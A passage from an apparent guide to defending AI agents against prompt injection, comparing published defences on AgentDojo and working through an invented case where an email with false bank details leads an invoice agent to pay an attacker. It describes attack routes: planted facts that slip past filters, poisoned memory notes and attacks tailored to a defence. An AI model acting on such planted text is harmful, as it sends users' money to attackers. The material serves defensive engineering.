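The test also had unusually good labels, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. A company has to label its fields without knowing the attacks, and a field wrongly marked as trusted gets no protection. FIDES also treats tool definitions and, by default, the user's messages as trusted. At the shop, the user is a customer who may be lying, so customer messages would need the untrusted label. Most refunds would then need approval or an exception to the policy.

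Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that comparisons like these are unfair to the defences, because a person can approve a blocked call. They measure the share of tasks an agent completes with at most *k* human interventions. The figures for FIDES with checks include only tasks completed without intervention, while those for the basic agent without checks are calculated as if a person would approve everything.

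Their own agent, PRUDENTIA, takes the policies into account when it plans. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text, which relabels the text as trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, the user endorses the email once instead of approving ten calls, so one mistaken endorsement would let all ten jobs through. On AgentDojo, PRUDENTIA reduced interventions by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES. But the researchers counted interventions in runs without attacks and assumed that people would approve, so the results don't measure how often people would catch a hostile email.

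These results come from benchmarks, not from customers' sessions. According to Kolluri and colleagues, products such as OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot rely on people to confirm consequential actions. Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code, for example, runs read-only tools without asking and requests approval for others. The vendors' fixes for EchoLeak and MemoryTrap were much narrower than a full system of labels.

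### Separating, filtering and detecting hostile text

AgentSys, a defence by Wen and colleagues, keeps raw tool results out of the main agent's context. The main agent first lists the fields it needs from a tool, such as a name and an email address. A temporary worker agent reads the raw result in its own context and returns only those fields, and the software then discards the worker's context. If the worker tries to call another tool that changes something, a validating model checks the call against the user's request without seeing the raw result. If the validator rejects the call, another model removes instructions from the result and the worker tries again, up to a fixed limit.

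Separation reduced successful attacks more than the validator and the cleaning step combined. Attacks succeeded in 2.19% of cases with those two removed, compared with 8.62% when both were kept but separation was removed. However, the main agent checks only that the worker returned a valid JSON object, so a text field can still contain hostile text. The validator also doesn't check the main agent's own calls, so the main agent could use a false account number from a requested field to make a payment.

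*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) describes a way to filter each tool result before the agent sees it. A model first specifies the expected data, its format and its limits, then extracts only that data. Long texts, such as an email that the user wants summarised, need a second step. The software gives the text to a model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does, the software can reject the text or have the model remove the part that triggered the call.

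This works because an instruction rarely looks like a date or an email address, but the filter can miss false data in the right format. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a user wants to pay a doctor, and a planted entry lists the attacker's address as the doctor's. The filter lets the address through because it has the right format and the agent calls no unexpected tool.

AgentSentry lets outside text into the context, then runs its replay test before the agent acts on it. If the proposed call disappears in a replay without the suspect instructions, the software removes them from the context, has the agent choose again and continues the task. In one set of attacks, the agent completed 92% of users' tasks this way, compared with 55% when the software stopped at each alarm. No attack succeeded in either version.

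The table gives results on AgentDojo. For Yu and colleagues, the attack figures cover the strongest of the attacks they tried.

| Defence and model | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Ordinary tasks without it | Ordinary tasks with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSys, GPT-4o mini | 30.7% | 0.8% | 63.5% | 64.4% |
| CaMeL, GPT-4o mini (run by Wen and colleagues) | 30.7% | 0% | 63.5% | 30.0% |
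| Filter by Yu and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B | 26.5% | 0.5% | 61.9% | 48.5% |
| Filter by Yu and colleagues, Qwen3-32B | 29.8% | 0.1% | 83.5% | 45.4% |
| AgentSentry, Qwen3-Max | 33.2% | 0% | 85.6% | 80.4% |

The models and attacks differ, so each defence is best compared with its own baseline. The developers of a competing system measured CaMeL's result using a small model, which may write poor plans. The defences also use more compute. AgentSys used about four times as many total tokens as the undefended agent, and CaMeL used about seven times as many. On harmless tasks, AgentSentry used 2.5 times as many tokens and raised the average time from 17 to 38 seconds.

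### Why a zero on a fixed test isn't enough

*AgentSentry* reports that all 949 attacks failed on each of three models, with a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 0.39% for the success rate. The interval accounts only for chance variation among attacks like those tested. It is probably too narrow even for those, because the 949 cases reuse 97 user tasks. The reported percentages also fit groups of 665, 140 and 144 cases, which add up to 949, so the researchers seem to have tried each of their three styles of attack on a different part of the benchmark.

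In harder tests of the same defence, the researchers spread attacks over longer sessions or passed them through memory. Of these 96 attacks, 11 succeeded, and the defence also intervened in 9 of 96 harmless sessions. The researchers then designed attacks against the defence itself. Of the 19 that succeeded against an undefended agent, two also succeeded against the defended one, and both supplied a false recipient as an ordinary fact.

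AgentSys did slightly worse against attackers who adapted. When a model repeatedly rewrote the hostile text, the overall attack success rate rose from 0.78% to 2.06%, and in banking it reached 6.94%.

AgentDojo's attacks consist mainly of planted instructions, which these defences are good at removing. The benchmark is a much weaker test of planted facts, which worked far more often than instructions when Choi and colleagues compared the two. A team can reasonably use one of these defences to reduce the number of attacks that reach its tools, but zero successful attacks on AgentDojo isn't enough reason to close a finding about a false account number.

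### Limits that don't depend on the model

A back-end check runs in the service that carries out the action and uses that service's own records instead of the agent's account of them. Before a refund, the shop's payment service would look up the order, the price, any earlier refunds and whether the item has been returned. It would also apply a daily limit for each customer. The check has to cover every route to the payment, including the retry job that skipped the original limit.

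Credentials should be narrow and expire quickly. When a customer logs in, ordinary software can issue the agent a credential that reads only that customer's record and expires after 15 minutes. A request for someone else's record then fails, however persuasive it is. The credential doesn't stop a false refund claim on the customer's own order. Anything created with it, such as a new login key, may keep working after the credential expires. Long tasks need renewals, and the software should check at each renewal that the customer is still logged in.

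A memory note should carry the label of the text it came from. In FIDES, anything a tool writes to storage takes the joined label of the call and its inputs, and later reads keep that label. With this rule, the false note about the kettle recall would still have been labeled untrusted two weeks later. The shop could let the agent use such a note to suggest a question to the customer, but not to justify a refund. The memory store should reject notes without a recorded origin, and summaries of a note should inherit its label.

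Rules need to be stored outside the conversation so that the software can restore them after each compaction. This prevents accidental loss, but in Chen's tests a false policy update still led some agents to break a restored rule. Code should therefore also enforce the most important rules. For example, to enforce the manager's ban on emailing customers before she approves the wording, the software can lock the mail tool and let only her unlock it.

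### What an approval prompt has to show

Suppose the invoice agent asks, "Pay Harlow Paper's invoice? The supplier has confirmed its new account." The clerk has no way to judge this, because the second sentence may repeat the attacker's claim. A useful prompt would show:

- **The exact action:** pay $4,200 to the account ending in 8841.
- **The request behind it:** the clerk asked for invoice 2217 to be paid this morning.
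- **The origin of each value:** the amount comes from the accounting system and the account number from an email by an outside sender.
- **Anything unusual:** the last 14 payments to this supplier went to a different account.
- **Whether it can be reversed:** the bank can recall the money only if the recipient's bank cooperates.

Ordinary software should fill in these fields from its own records. If the model adds a reason, the prompt should mark it as the model's explanation. The approval should apply only to the values on the screen, so a different amount or account needs a new approval. A request to endorse a whole document should show the raw text.

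The clerk also needs a way to check the claim without relying on the agent, such as the supplier's phone number from the register. A number from the suspicious email would connect the clerk to the attacker.

Costa and colleagues warn that frequent prompts cause fatigue, so the software should handle routine cases automatically. If it doesn't prompt the clerk about a payment to the usual account for a matching invoice, the clerk is more likely to read the prompt about a payment to a new account.

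### Closing the invoice finding

In this invented continuation of the invoice case, the team has traced the account number in the payment call to an outsider's email returned by the inbox search. The company has lost $4,200. The team first proposes a filter that hides any email whose sender isn't on the supplier's record.

The filter stops the original email. The reviewer then tries a variant, sending the same false bank details from the supplier's own address, as an attacker with access to the supplier's mailbox could. The filter lets this email through. The team therefore adds a back-end limit so that the payment service pays only the account on the supplier register. Changing the register requires an employee to call the supplier on the number already on file.

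The reviewer retests on an isolated copy of the system, with 50 runs in each condition:

| Fix in place | Sender of the false details | Payments attempted to the false account | Payments made to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Outsider | 31 | 31 |
| Filter | Outsider | 0 | 0 |
| Filter | Supplier's mailbox | 29 | 29 |
| Filter and register check | Supplier's mailbox | 30 | 0 |
| Register check only | Outsider | 32 | 0 |

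The last row matters because the filter would otherwise prevent the original email from being used to test the register check. The agent is still as easy to fool, but the payment service refuses the call. The reviewer also reads the code of the check, confirms that batch payments and retries go through it, and makes sure the agent's account can't edit the register.

Next, the reviewer tests ordinary work. The agent pays all 40 invoices from suppliers whose details haven't changed. Ten more come from suppliers that really have changed banks, and the payment service holds these until an employee has made the call. All ten then go through, some a day late. The head of accounts decides the delay is acceptable.

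### Clean-up and the decision to close

The fix prevents further bad payments but doesn't reverse the one already made or remove what the attack left behind. The team saves copies of the email, the logs and the memory entries before cleaning up, which could destroy the evidence.

The team then removes the false bank details from the agent's memory, including any copies and summaries, and repeats the search to confirm that none remain. Sessions that were open during the attack still have the email in their history, so the team ends them and starts new ones.

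The agent's old payment credential allowed payments to any account. The team issues a replacement that works only through the new check and revokes the old credential so that a forgotten script can't use it to bypass the register. If a credential had appeared in the context or in a tool's output, the team would also have to assume that someone had copied it. They would review everything done with that credential since the email arrived, including any login keys, forwarding rules or scheduled jobs created with it.

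Finally, the team looks for other completed actions that relied on the same email. It searches all payments for the false account number, including those employees made by hand after reading the agent's summaries. It finds one more, for $900, and asks the bank to recall both payments. The bank recovers the $900 but not the $4,200. The company still owes the supplier for both invoices, so it pays them again, this time to the correct account, and records the $4,200 as a loss.

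The reviewer can close the finding when each requirement has evidence:

| Requirement | Evidence in this case |
|---|---|
| The team understands the path | The trace from the email to the payment call |
| The original attack and known variants no longer cause harm | The retest, run on the same version that the company now uses |
| Ordinary work still succeeds | The 50 genuine invoices |
| Clean-up is complete | The repeated memory search, the revoked credential and the outcome of both recalls |
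| Someone has accepted the remaining risk | A signed note from the head of accounts |

An attacker could still deceive the employee who makes the call, or the agent could pay a false invoice to a genuine supplier's account. The head of accounts is a suitable owner for these remaining risks because she controls the budget and the procedure for the calls, while the developers who built the agent control neither. In her note, she names both risks, sets a review date in six months and lists the changes that would reopen the finding sooner, such as a new payment route or permission for the agent to edit the register.
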